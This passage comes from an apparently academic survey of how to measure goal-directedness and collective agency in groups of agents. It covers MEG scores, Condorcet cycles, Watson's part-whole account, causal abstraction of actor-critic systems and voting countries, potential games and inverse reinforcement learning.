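The surplus from voting can disappear in the same way. So far, the three voters have all seen the question and sometimes answered it badly. Suppose instead that each receives a separate piece of evidence that points to the right answer 80% of the time, and always follows it. If the diagram records this evidence, each member scores 0.693 because it makes the best possible use of what it observes. The group also scores 0.693, because following the majority is the best possible use of all three pieces of evidence. The group is still right more often than its members, but under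 MEG this now counts as the result of better information, not of a stronger pursuit of the goal.

An analyst who finds a surplus should therefore check what the members could see. For example, copies of a program that share a random seed could match each other's choices perfectly while looking random to anyone who didn't know about the seed. Whether the seed belongs in the diagram as an observation depends on how the programs work, and a record of their choices alone may not be enough to determine that.

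### The ceiling on the group score

How large a surplus is possible under the single-planner model? Let A be the combination of the members' actions, O what the planner observes, and N the number of possible combinations. The score is the average log probability that the best model agent gives to A, plus ln N. No forecaster can do better on average than one who knows the true probabilities, and that forecaster's average is minus the entropy of A given O. Hence

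single-planner score ≤ ln N − H(A | O)

N is the product of the members' numbers of options, n₁ × n₂ × … × n_k, so its logarithm is a sum. Adding and subtracting each member's own entropy gives

ln N − H(A | O) = Σ_i [ln n_i − H(A_i | O)] + [Σ_i H(A_i | O) − H(A | O)]

The first sum measures how much better than random guessing an observer could predict each member's action separately. The second bracket measures the statistical dependence among the actions, or how much better an observer could predict them together than separately. It is zero if the actions are independent given O. For two members, it equals the information, in nats, that one member's action provides about the other's.

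| Behaviour | Supposed goal | Own predictability | Dependence | Ceiling | Single-planner score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two members follow a hidden coin | Match | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Two members independently choose A 80% of the time | Match | 0.385 | 0 | 0.385 | 0.066 |
| Three independent ballots, each right 80% of the time | Right majority | 0.578 | 0 | 0.578 | 0.359 |
| Three identical ballots, right 80% of the time | Right majority | 0.578 | 1.001 | 1.579 | 0.193 |

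The pair that follows the hidden coin reaches its ceiling, and all of its score comes from dependence. But dependence does not always help. When the three voters make identical mistakes, their ballots become much easier to predict together and the ceiling nearly triples, but the score falls because wanting a right answer does not explain why they would all be wrong at the same time.

The group's maximum score is lower under the separate-choice model. Its model agents choose independently given their observations, so the model can't predict any dependence between the members' choices that those observations don't explain. The group's score is therefore at most the sum of the members' own predictabilities, with each member's entropy calculated from what that member observes. This is why the pair with the hidden coin scores zero.

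A high ceiling is not evidence of a goal. If an analyst allowed any utility function over the observations and the complete combination of actions, they could choose the logarithm of the true probabilities. A softmax with β = 1 would then reproduce the group's behaviour exactly, and the score would equal the ceiling, or approach it in the limit if some combinations never occur. The ceiling is therefore the score a group gets when the utility function merely restates its behaviour. A goal explains the group's behaviour to the extent that a utility function of the chosen target variables scores close to this ceiling.

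Members' choices can also depend on each other in a way that doesn't show up in any pair. Suppose three members choose A or B so that the number of Bs is always even, with AAA, ABB, BAB and BBA equally likely. Each member looks random, and so does each pair, because all four combinations of two letters are equally common. The three together score 0.693 for the goal of an even number of Bs, but no utility function over the choices of only one or two of them gives a score above zero.

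### Perfect members and a group that scores zero

A vote can also destroy the appearance of a goal. Three members rank the options A, B and C as follows:

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

The group votes on two options at a time, and the three possible pairs come up equally often. Each member votes for the option it ranks higher. Members 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Members 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and members 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. This cyclic majority preference is Condorcet's voting paradox, which is separate from his jury theorem.

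The target variable is the option chosen, and the utility function can be any function over the three options. If member 1 made the choices alone, a utility of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C would predict every choice. Member 1 therefore gets the maximum score of 0.693 per choice, and so do the other two members with their own utility functions.

The group scores exactly zero. Over the three pairs it chooses A, B and C once each, so its average utility is the average of the three options' utilities. Choosing at random from each pair gives the same average, since each option appears in two pairs and is chosen half the time. This is true for every utility function over the options. The best model agent must obtain the same average utility as the group, so it is the one that chooses at random. Assuming that the group has a goal therefore predicts its choices no better than guessing does.

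Yet someone who knows the three majority results can predict every later vote, so the ceiling is 0.693 while the score is zero. A rule such as "choose A over B, B over C, and C over A" describes the group completely. Under the Bayesian comparison, the group would clearly count as a device built from three agents.

The score of exactly zero depends on how often each pair comes up. If the group votes on A against B 40% of the time, on B against C 40% of the time, and on C against A 20% of the time, its score rises to 0.051. Fixing the order of votes changes the result more. If the group always votes first on A against B and then on the winner against C, it always ends up with C. Scored on the final option over both votes, it gets 0.693 out of a possible 1.386 and seems to want C. Someone who controlled the order could make the same group seem to want A or B instead.

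Cycles are not very common in groups this small. If three members' rankings were picked at random, they would produce a cycle 5.6% of the time (12 of the 216 possible sets of rankings). But the example shows that a group can be less goal-directed than its least goal-directed member.

### Watson's account of parts and wholes

Biologists similarly ask whether an organism has more agency than its cells. Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, argues that a system's agency can exceed the sum of its parts' agency. He assumes a goal for each part, which can be as simple as a ball's tendency to roll downhill, and asks whether the relationships among the parts help them reach those goals. He doesn't try to say which systems are agents in absolute terms.

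The parts of a system often interfere with one another. If several balls roll down separate slopes, they all reach the bottom. But if one ball's descent pushes another uphill, the system may settle where no small movement helps, leaving some balls stuck partway down. Watson calls this unresolved conflict frustration. To measure problem-solving competency, he compares the total frustration when the system settles under its original organisation with the total under a new one, calculating both from the original conflicts. If the new organisation leaves less frustration, the system has become better at resolving the conflicts between its parts.

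A system's frustration usually has to rise for a while before it can get from a poor resting place to a better one. Watson treats this delayed gratification as the mark of goal-directed behaviour. Random jolts that dislodge the system don't count, because it has to move in a direction that leads somewhere better. Its organisation must therefore contain information about the problem. A minimal case is a ball's momentum, which can carry the ball over a small bump. This helps if the slope so far is a good guide to what lies beyond, but momentum stores only one direction.

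Watson describes how a system could acquire such information without a designer. A network whose connections represent the conflicts among its units settles into some fairly good arrangement when left alone. The network is then disturbed repeatedly, and each time it settles, the connections that support its new arrangement are strengthened slightly. Better arrangements tend to be reachable from more starting points, so the network visits them more often and reinforces them more. Over time it finds good arrangements more reliably, and can find some that it has never visited before.

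In a related model of a social network, which Watson takes from Davies and colleagues, self-interested agents can learn to pay more attention to some relationships than to others. Their total utility then sometimes falls at first but ends up higher than it could have in the old network, even though nobody rewards the group for its total.

The calculation doesn't quite match the claim about a sum. Watson compares the same parts under two organisations and shows that one serves them better than the other, but he doesn't give each part a separate amount of agency to add up. He also accepts that the answer depends on how an observer divides the system and which goals the observer assigns to the parts. An organism that has more agency than its cells under one set of assumptions may have none under another.

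Other biologists and philosophers disagree about how far to take such language. *Mind Everywhere* defines an agent as a system that can promote its goals, and counts a collection of parts as an agent if the parts work together towards goals at a different scale from their own. Watson's account requires only the parts to have goals. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, more cautiously treat explanations in terms of goals as tools, and ask when they are useful for cells and tissues. Such explanations can be shorter than step-by-step accounts and can suggest hypotheses. *Biological agency* goes further and rejects the idea that organisms have a kind of agency that physiology, development and natural selection can't explain. This criticism applies only partly to Watson. He accepts for the sake of argument that a mechanistic account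 of how a system works is available in principle, but denies that the separate histories of the parts can explain why the system is organised as it is.

In the voting examples, Watson's standard sometimes agrees with MEG and sometimes conflicts with it. This comparison uses only his idea of how well a group serves its parts, because none of the examples involves delayed gratification. When three members with independent errors vote on one answer, each gets the right answer 89.6% of the time, compared with 80% alone, so the group serves its members' goal better than they could themselves. It also has a higher MEG.

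The two measures conflict for the circular majority. Each member gets its preferred option in two of the three pairs, so the group satisfies six of the members' nine preferences. If the group instead consistently followed member 1's ranking, its MEG would rise from zero to the maximum of 0.693, but it would satisfy only five preferences, three of member 1's and one of each other member's. No other consistent ranking would satisfy more than five, so by Watson's standard these three members are better off in a group that has no consistent goal.

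## Collective agency as a valid simplified causal model

MEG scores a group on what it does in the situations it actually meets. But the two pairs of bear hunters did exactly the same things and differed only in what each hunter would have done if the other had been late. Such differences are central to *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026). The paper counts a group as one agent if a simple causal model with a single rational agent correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the group. This definition builds on an earlier causal account of individual agents.

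### Systems that adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system whose policy would change if its actions had different consequences. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe reliably produces one outcome, but it isn't an agent under this definition because its size wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe.

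Their mouse stands in the middle of three icy squares and chooses left or right without seeing the cheese. It moves the way it chose 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right finds it 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time. If someone starts putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it should switch to choosing left. It should also switch if the cheese is still on the right 90% of the time but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slips.

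To represent such changes, Kenton and colleagues give every ordinary variable a mechanism variable, which sets that variable's probabilities. In the example, the mechanisms are the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese. An arrow from one mechanism to another means that changing the first changes the second. An experimenter can find these arrows by changing one mechanism at a time while holding all the others fixed. Here, arrows run from the ice and the cheese to the mouse's policy. If the experimenter then makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to the ice, which shows that the ice mattered only because it affected whether the mouse got the cheese.

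For a mouse that always goes to the cheese it sees, the Bayesian comparison gave even odds between a goal and a simple rule. The experiment can settle which description is right, because they predict different behaviour if someone reverses the mouse's steering. Kenton and colleagues make this criticism of Orseau and colleagues' method. They argue that with so few possible behaviours, a goal can't make the description shorter, and that a method that looks only at what a system does may mistake the rock for an agent.

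Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on what one includes in the system. If someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues generally count the process of training a reinforcement-learning policy as an agent, but not the trained policy once it has stopped learning.

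MacDermott and colleagues, who were inspired by this work, object that the test gives a yes-or-no answer rather than a degree. The result also depends on how the analyst draws the diagram. A mouse passes if the diagram treats the cheese's location as a mechanism to which the mouse's policy adapts, but fails if it treats the location as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, even though the two diagrams describe essentially the same situation.

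The algorithm has a more specific problem with groups, because it assigns two decisions to the same agent if both respond to the same utility. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a robot tries to help a human whose preferences it can learn only by watching what the human does. The human and the robot share a utility, so the algorithm merges them into one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a mistake and leave fixing it to future work. Any account of collective agency has to specify what a group needs beyond a shared goal to count as one agent.

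### Rationality as a list of permitted policies

Jørgensen and colleagues keep the mechanism variables and state the standard of rationality explicitly. For every setting of the other mechanisms, a rationality relation lists the policies that a rational agent with a given utility function could adopt. Under best-response rationality, their main example, these are the policies with the highest expected utility given everything else, including the other agents' policies. Relative to a rationality relation and a utility function, a mechanism is an agent if its policy is on the list in every setting.

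This definition excludes nothing by itself, because if the utility function gives every outcome the same value, every policy is a best response and even the rock counts as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

The added condition excludes the rock, but it doesn't require the utility function to explain why the policy changes. A machine whose behaviour changes haphazardly whenever its surroundings do meets the definition of a non-trivial agent under a constant utility function, because its policies differ and all of them are best responses. MEG assigns the machine zero goal-directedness for that utility function. An analyst who uses the causal definition therefore has to specify a utility function under which some policies are suboptimal.

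### Two models that must agree

The philosophers' requirements for group agency usually concern the members' shared intentions or the group's internal organisation. Jørgensen and colleagues instead take what they call a behavioural or "black-box" approach, in which a group is a collective agent if treating it as an agent predicts its behaviour. Not all philosophers who infer agency from behaviour accept this. *Explaining collective agency*, from the SCOOP research programme, argues for a position it calls internalist, in which an interpreter can't disregard a group's inner workings and the members' intentional states have a central role. In practice, Jørgensen and colleagues' 2026 definition still involves the members, because the analyst needs a detailed model of them, or experiments on them, to check the simple model of the group as an agent.

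The check compares two causal models. The detailed model M contains all the members, while the simple model M* has fewer variables and a single agent in place of several. The analyst supplies two translations. One, written τ, converts values of the detailed variables into values of the simple ones, for instance by adding up the members' outputs. The other, written ω, converts interventions on the detailed mechanisms into interventions on the simple ones. The simple model is a mechanised abstraction of the detailed one if

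P_S(M; y)(τ(V)) = P_S(M*; ω(y))(V*)

for every intervention y that ω covers. Here V and V* are the variables of the two models. S(M; y) is the set of solutions of the detailed model after the intervention, meaning the arrangements in which every member's policy fits all the others.

To calculate the left side, the analyst intervenes on the group, lets the members settle, and translates the result into the terms of the simple model. To calculate the right side, the analyst translates the intervention first and works out what the single agent would do. The two results must match, even without an intervention.

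Each side is a set of probability distributions because a group can often settle in more than one way. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with two people who want to spend the evening together, one of whom prefers opera and the other football. In the three solutions, both go to the opera, both go to the football, or each picks at random, going to their favourite with probability two-thirds. A valid simple model has to reproduce all three.

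An abstraction is strong if every setting of the simple model's mechanisms corresponds to some real intervention, so the simple model can't contain hypothetical changes that nobody could produce. ω doesn't have to cover every real intervention. An analyst can leave some out, but the verdict then applies only to those that remain.

### The actor and the critic

Actor-critic systems are a common design in reinforcement learning. In the simplest case, the actor takes one action, which affects the state of the world and, through it, the reward. The critic forecasts the reward for each possible action. The actor's utility is the critic's forecast for the action it takes, and the critic's utility is minus the squared difference between that forecast and the actual reward. Neither agent's utility is the reward itself, yet together they seem to maximise it.

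Kenton and colleagues trace the puzzle to a question from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. An analyst might reasonably draw the critic as the only agent. The standard graphical method for finding a system's incentives implies that the critic isn't trying to influence the state or the reward, because neither lies on the path from the forecast to the critic's utility. That conclusion is wrong in any practical sense. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds two agents instead. They also drew a coarser diagram with a single reward-maximising agent and described it as accurate too, but gave no argument for that claim.

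Jørgensen and colleagues supply the argument. Let there be two actions and two states, 0 and 1. The probability of reward is r₀ in state 0 and r₁ in state 1, and action a leads to state 1 with probability s_a. The critic's forecast for action a is

q_a = (1 − s_a) · r₀ + s_a · r₁

and the actor takes whichever action has the higher forecast. But the right side is also the true expected reward of action a. A single agent that maximised reward would therefore take the same action, whatever the four probabilities were.

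In an invented example with r₀ = 0.2, r₁ = 0.9, s₀ = 0.3 and s₁ = 0.6, the critic forecasts 0.41 for action 0 and 0.62 for action 1, so the actor takes action 1. Swapping the two reward probabilities changes the forecasts to 0.69 and 0.48, and the actor switches to action 0. The one-agent model predicts this switch without including a critic. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this model is a strong mechanised abstraction, in which the single agent is a best responder with the reward as its utility.

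The proof assumes that the critic forecasts correctly for both actions, but the critic's utility doesn't guarantee this. Its error depends only on its forecast for the action the actor takes, so its forecast for the other action doesn't affect its utility. With the original numbers, suppose the critic correctly forecasts 0.41 for action 0 but forecasts 0.10 for action 1, which is far too low. The actor takes action 0, and neither can do better by changing alone, so the pair keeps collecting 0.41 when it could get 0.62. (This example is worked out here from the published utilities.) Real training methods usually make the actor try other actions now and then, which exposes such errors. The pair's apparent pursuit of reward therefore depends on that exploration as well as on their utilities.

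The one-agent model also leaves out the critic, so ω covers interventions on the state, the reward and the actor's choice, but not on the critic. If an engineer reversed the critic's forecasts, the actor would start choosing the worse action, and the one-agent model could not represent what had happened. The model predicts well how the system responds to changes in its environment, but it can't predict how the system responds to internal damage.

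### Parts that never adapt

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result in the opposite direction (Proposition 16). Roughly, a group cannot adapt if none of its members do. A part has an independent mechanism if its policy stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms. Suppose that a simple model is a strong mechanised abstraction of a detailed one, that all the parts making up one of its variables have independent mechanisms, and that the translation of what this variable observes loses no information. Then the variable is not a non-trivial agent.

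To see why, take any two settings of the simple model's other mechanisms. Because the abstraction is strong, a real intervention produces each one. The parts follow the same fixed rules under both interventions, so the same observation leads to the same actions with the same probabilities. This remains true in the simple model because the translation keeps every observation distinct. The supposed agent therefore behaves identically in both settings. Since the settings were arbitrary, it never adapts to changes in the other mechanisms.

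The condition about lost information is easy to overlook. Suppose a heater is on exactly when the temperature is below 15°, but the simple model records only whether it is below 20°. Most readings below 20° are also below 15° in winter, so the heater is on for most of them, but it is on for few of them in spring. In the simple model, the heater seems to change its policy with the seasons, although its rule stays the same. An analyst who describes a group's observations too coarsely could likewise find an agent where the members have only fixed habits.

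The causal account can disagree sharply with MEG. The panel of three voters who were each right 80% of the time had a MEG score of 0.359 nats for giving right answers. If those voters follow fixed rules, and would answer the same way even if right answers started to do harm, the proposition rules out a non-trivial agent, but the MEG score doesn't change. The same applies to a group of trained policies that have stopped learning. If the system includes their training, the mechanisms are no longer independent and the proposition doesn't apply.

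The proposition also does not specify when a group of adapting members does form an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues leave a fuller theory of this to future work, and one of their examples shows that adapting members with an identical goal may still not form one.

### Two agents with one payoff

Two members each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. The pair that had settled on a bad convention in the earlier comparison had these same payoffs. Both members are best responders with the same utility function, so Kenton and colleagues' algorithm would assign the two choices to one agent.

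A single agent choosing for both would pick 1 and 1. But two agents that each best-respond to the other can also settle on 0 and 0, since an agent that switches alone gets nothing. The detailed model has two solutions and the one-agent model has one, so the two sides of the equation differ and the abstraction fails.

*Team Reasoning*, on how people choose in such games, points out a third equilibrium, in which each member chooses the better option only one-third of the time. Its average payoff of 0.67 is the lowest of the three, and lower than the 0.75 members would get by choosing either option with equal probability. Jørgensen and colleagues exclude this equilibrium by allowing only definite choices.

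MEG scores, calculated here from the definition, support the verdict for the bad outcomes. Each member's scores are calculated with the other member as part of the environment, and the group's scores are calculated with the single-planner model.

| Outcome | Average payoff | Each member's score (maximum 0.693) | Single-planner score (maximum 1.386) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose 0 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.044 |
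| Both choose 1 | 2 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| Each chooses 1 a third of the time | 0.67 | 0 | 0.005 |

When both members choose 0, each has the highest possible score, because 0 is its only good choice given what the other does. The group's score is close to zero, since a planner with the same average payoff of 1 (β = 0.35) would pick this combination only 26% of the time, barely more than the 25% expected from random guessing.

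When both members choose 1, MEG gives the pair the maximum score, because a single planner would have made the same choices. The causal definition still rejects the one-agent model, because it considers every solution the pair could settle on, and best responders could also have settled on the other one. MEG evaluates only the solution they reached. The causal definition is the safer guide to what the pair will do after the next change in payoffs, provided that the detailed model correctly describes how the members reason.

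The same two members can become a collective agent if they reason differently. In what Jørgensen and colleagues call first-mover rationality, each member chooses as if the other will see its choice and respond as well as possible. On that assumption, choosing 0 would yield a payoff of 1 and choosing 1 a payoff of 2, so both choose 1. If the members have correct beliefs about each other's goals, the one-agent model becomes a strong mechanised abstraction.

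The idea has a forerunner in game theory. In *Payoff Dominance and the Stackelberg Heuristic*, Colman and Bacharach (1997) describe a form of reasoning in which players assume that their co-players will anticipate their thinking. They offer it as a psychological explanation of why people find the equilibrium that is better for everyone compelling, even though the standard assumptions of rationality don't single it out. They also prove that in every game of common interests, the strategies players choose this way form an equilibrium. Players can also reach the same outcome through team reasoning, in which each person asks what the group should do and then does their part.

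First-mover reasoning works so well here because one outcome is better than all the others. In the matching game from the earlier comparison, matching on A and matching on B are equally good. Each member, reasoning as a first mover, may then pick either letter, and the two may pick different ones. So first-mover rationality doesn't guarantee a collective agent in that game unless the members also break ties in the same way. (The published example doesn't cover ties, and this conclusion comes from applying the definition to them.)

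### Five countries and three voting systems

Jørgensen and colleagues turned the definition into a measurement by simulating five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Every citizen benefits from their own country's pollution, with diminishing returns, and is harmed by the world's total pollution. The simulation then changes citizens' tastes, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculates the new equilibrium among all the voters.

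In the simple model, each country is a single agent with a utility function of the same form as a citizen's:

U_c = A_c · q_c − B_c · q_c² − D_c · Q²

where q_c is the country's own pollution and Q is the world total. If every country plays its best response, then

q_c = α_c/2 − δ_c · Q

with α_c = A_c/B_c, the country's taste for pollution, and δ_c = D_c/B_c, its concern about the total. Jørgensen and colleagues assumed that the interventions change only α. They estimated δ by changing tastes in the other countries and observing how each country responded. A neural network then learned to convert interventions on the citizens into a value of α for each country, so this network plays the part of ω. They trained it on 1,000 interventions and tested it on 500 others.

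They compared three voting systems. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) system, payments give citizens an incentive to report their preferences honestly, and the country chooses the pollution level that maximises its citizens' total utility. Under median voting, the country adopts the median of the levels its citizens want. Under random dictatorship, it draws one citizen at random and follows that citizen's preferences. The table gives the average error in predicted pollution, summed over the five countries. The baseline always predicts the pollution level that occurs when there is no intervention.

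| Voting system | Error of baseline | Error of one-agent-per-country model | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | −9.3% |

For scale, world pollution without an intervention is about 8.3 if every citizen has average tastes and countries use VCG.

The VCG result had to be good, because adding up utility functions of this form gives another of the same form. A country that maximises its citizens' total utility is therefore exactly the agent in the simple model. Jørgensen and colleagues say this, and include VCG as a simple case in which they know the true parameters. The remaining error measures how well the network learned.

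Median voting is a better test, because nothing guarantees that a median behaves like a utility maximiser. But the network could be responsible for much of the success. Rearranging the formula above gives

α_c = 2(q_c + δ_c · Q)

so for any pollution levels whatever, some values of α make the one-agent model exactly right. Take a country of 180 average citizens, with δ = 0.36. If it pollutes 1.5 and the world total is 8.3, its α is 9. Suppose that an absurd voting rule doubled its pollution and brought the total to 9.8. The model would still fit perfectly, with an α of about 13.1. The same calculation works for any δ. If a vote always gives the same result for the same preferences, a flexible enough network can therefore fit it, however badly the country serves any goal. The low error for median voting shows that the required values of α are easy to learn from 1,000 examples, which is weaker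 evidence than it first appears.

Comparing against the constant baseline doesn't separate the two explanations, because any method that uses the interventions should beat one that ignores them. Under VCG, for instance, pollution is a linear function of the interventions, so an ordinary regression could predict it without modeling agents. Training the same network to predict pollution directly would give a more informative comparison. If it did just as well, treating countries as agents would have added nothing to the prediction.

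One could also restrict the network so that each country's α depends only on its own citizens. In the simulation, the network receives the interventions on all 1,000 citizens, so it can account for one country's response to events abroad by changing that country's supposed tastes, α. With the restriction, the model would have to predict responses to other countries through δ alone. It could fail at this, so success would be real evidence that the countries respond to one another as agents do.

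Random dictatorship failed for a different reason. The baseline error is nearly four times as large as for the other systems, so most of the variation in pollution comes from which dictators are drawn. A model given only the interventions can't predict that. The network probably fitted some of this noise, which would explain why it did worse than the constant. Yet once the dictators are known, each country behaves exactly like one rational agent, its dictator. The −9.3% shows that the country isn't the same agent from one draw to the next, and doesn't measure how irrationally it behaves on any one draw.

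### How flexible the translation may be

The definition puts almost no limit on ω, and Jørgensen and colleagues believe that any further restrictions should come from the particular application. Research on the inner workings of neural networks shows what can go wrong without them. Researchers support the claim that a network implements some simple algorithm by finding a map between the network's internal states and the algorithm's steps, then checking that interventions on one have the matching effects on the other. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm.

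They also produced such matches in practice, including for a task in which a language model must work out which of two named people is the recipient of an action. Their maps perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to models with random, untrained weights, which can't do the task. The theorem concerns networks and algorithms, so it doesn't directly prove that any group matches any collective agent. But the difficulty is the same as with the neural network in the voting simulation, where a flexible translation can perform the computation that the simple model is supposed to perform.

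Most researchers in that field avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps. Without that restriction, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between simpler maps and more accurate ones. But they found that the complexity needed for a perfect match fell as a language model's training progressed. Researchers studying groups could make the same comparison by reporting how accurately the one-agent model predicts with a simple translation and how much the accuracy improves as the translation becomes more complex.

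## Group scores without a group goal

A high MEG score for some utility function U shows that a group pursues U only if the group does well by U rather than badly, its success is not a by-product of members pursuing other things, no other utility function explains the behaviour equally well, and the result does not depend on how the analyst set up the problem. Each of these assumptions can fail even in a group of two. As before, the group scores are new calculations from the definition by MacDermott and colleagues.

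### Two members pulling a rope

Two members hold opposite ends of a rope, and each can pull or rest. If only one pulls, the rope moves towards that member. If both pull or both rest, it stays where it is. Each member has a utility of +1 if the rope moves towards it, −1 if the rope moves away and 0 if the rope stays still. Both always pull, so the rope never moves.

Now suppose the group's goal is to keep the rope still, although neither member wants a stalemate. Two of the four combinations of actions achieve this goal, so the single-planner model gives the pair a score of 0.693. The separate-choice model gives it 1.386, the maximum, because a member who expects the other to pull can keep the rope still only by pulling too.

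The members' own goals don't explain the pair's behaviour. The pair scores zero for moving the rope towards member 1 and zero for moving it towards member 2. It also scores zero for the sum of the two utilities, because one member's gain always equals the other's loss, so the sum is the same whatever they do. An analyst who searched through every utility function of the rope's movement would conclude that the pair's goal is to keep the rope still, because that goal has the highest score.

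Scoring the members one at a time doesn't help show whether they are competing or cooperating. Since member 2 always pulls, member 1 can choose only between a stalemate and a loss. Pulling is its only good choice whether it wants to win or to keep the rope still, so it scores 0.693 for both goals, and so does member 2. The record would be identical if the two were working together to keep the rope still.

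### Reliable failure

In a prisoner's dilemma, two members each cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A member gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so two self-interested members both defect.

Suppose the group goal is the total payoff, which is 6 if both members cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. A pair that always defects gets the maximum unsigned score for this goal, 1.386, because mutual defection is the only combination that produces the lowest total. A pair that always cooperates gets the same score. If one member always cooperates and the other always defects, the total of 5 is close to the best possible, but the single-planner score is only 0.063, because random choices would already average 4.5 and two different combinations give 5.

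The signed version gives mutual defection a score of −1.386, which at least shows the direction. But an analyst could wrongly conclude that the pair wants to make itself worse off, when each member is only trying to do well for itself. Raising a lone cooperator's payoff from 0 to 2 would distinguish these explanations. A self-interested member facing a defector would then switch to cooperating, because 2 is more than 1. A pair that wanted the lowest total would keep defecting, because that total would still be 2, compared with 6 or 7 for the other combinations.

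### What selfish drivers minimise

In both examples, it is easy to see that nobody wants the outcome, but this is harder to see when individual choices add up to something that looks designed. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) traces the study of inefficient outcomes of individual choices back at least to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. The standard example, named after him, has two roads between the same two places.

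Suppose drivers can choose between two roads. The first always takes an hour, and the second takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it. The second road is never slower than the first, so every driver takes it and the trip takes an hour. If half of them took each road, the average would be ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75 hours, the lowest possible average. Selfish driving therefore takes 4/3 as long as necessary. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* cites a theorem by Roughgarden and Tardos that this is the worst possible ratio on any network where travel times increase linearly with traffic.

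The drivers don't minimise the average travel time, but they do minimise something:

average travel time = (1 − x) + x²

potential = (1 − x) + x²/2

The average is lowest at x = ½, but the potential keeps falling until x = 1, where the drivers end up. The potential includes only the delay each driver would face at the moment of joining if the drivers joined the second road one after another. It leaves out the delay each newcomer causes for those already there, which a selfish driver also ignores.

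Endriss (2024), in *Congestion Games*, gives the general definition. A game is a potential game if there is one function P of all the members' actions such that, whenever a single member i changes its action,

u_i(a) − u_i(a′_i, a_−i) = P(a) − P(a′_i, a_−i)

Here u_i is member i's payoff, a is the original combination of actions, a′_i is member i's new action and a_−i stands for the actions of the others. The members may want quite different things, but P rises by exactly what a member gains. At the combination with the highest P, no member can gain by changing alone, so every finite potential game has at least one equilibrium in definite choices. Monderer and Shapley proved this in 1996. (For costs such as travel times, the potential falls when a driver saves time.)

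The other two examples are also potential games. For the rope, P is the number of members pulling. In the prisoner's dilemma, P rises by 2 when the first member defects and by 1 when the second does. Matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't, is not a potential game. The players could take turns switching, with the player who switches gaining 2 each time, and return to the starting combination after four switches. P would then have to be 8 higher than before at the same combination, which is impossible.

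Potential games are common. *Statics and dynamics of selfish interactions in distributed service systems* (2014) reports that any of them can be written as a congestion game, in which members choose among resources and the payoff from each resource depends on how many use it. It lists road and network routing, shared bandwidth and decisions to enter a market as examples. *Ordinary and Prophet Planning under Uncertainty in Bernoulli Congestion Games* (2019) proves that a potential still exists when it is uncertain who will take part, and that it is the average of the potentials for the possible sets of players. *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games* (2008) shows that a slightly modified potential has its minimum at an equilibrium for drivers who tolerate somewhat slower routes.

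With two drivers, one can calculate the scores directly. Suppose the first road takes 1.1 hours, so that neither driver is indifferent between the roads, and the second takes half an hour for one car and an hour for two. Both drivers take the second road.

| Cars on the second road | Total travel time | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The pair has a lower potential than any other combination, so its score for minimising the potential is 1.386. Its signed single-planner score for minimising total travel time is −0.168.

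The fit remains just as good if the drivers make mistakes. Suppose they reconsider their routes one at a time and choose by softmax, each looking only at its own travel time. When a driver switches routes, its travel time and the potential change by the same amount. In the long run, each combination of routes therefore occurs with probability proportional to exp(−β × potential), which is the single-planner model of a group that wants a low potential. An analyst who recorded only the routes in use would find that this goal explains everything predictable about them.

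Assuming that each driver wants a short journey predicts the same traffic as assuming that the drivers, as a group, want a low potential. It also predicts what a driver would do alone on the road. Someone who thinks that goals are nothing more than useful predictions might still accept the group goal, but it adds no predictions to those from the individual goals.

### Many utility functions for the same behaviour

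Even for a single agent, behaviour rarely identifies one utility function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) work out the set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The set always contains the function that is zero everywhere. MEG rules out constant functions like this one, but many others remain.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe exactly what an agent's policy leaves undetermined about its reward function under three common models of behaviour. Two of these are softmax models like the ones behind MEG. In these two models, two reward functions lead to the same policy if and only if they differ only by one or both of two changes. The first adds a bonus for entering a state and a penalty for leaving it that, after discounting, cancels the bonus. The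 second changes how an action's reward depends on its outcome but keeps the action's average reward the same. Neither change affects how the reward function ranks policies as long as the environment stays the same.

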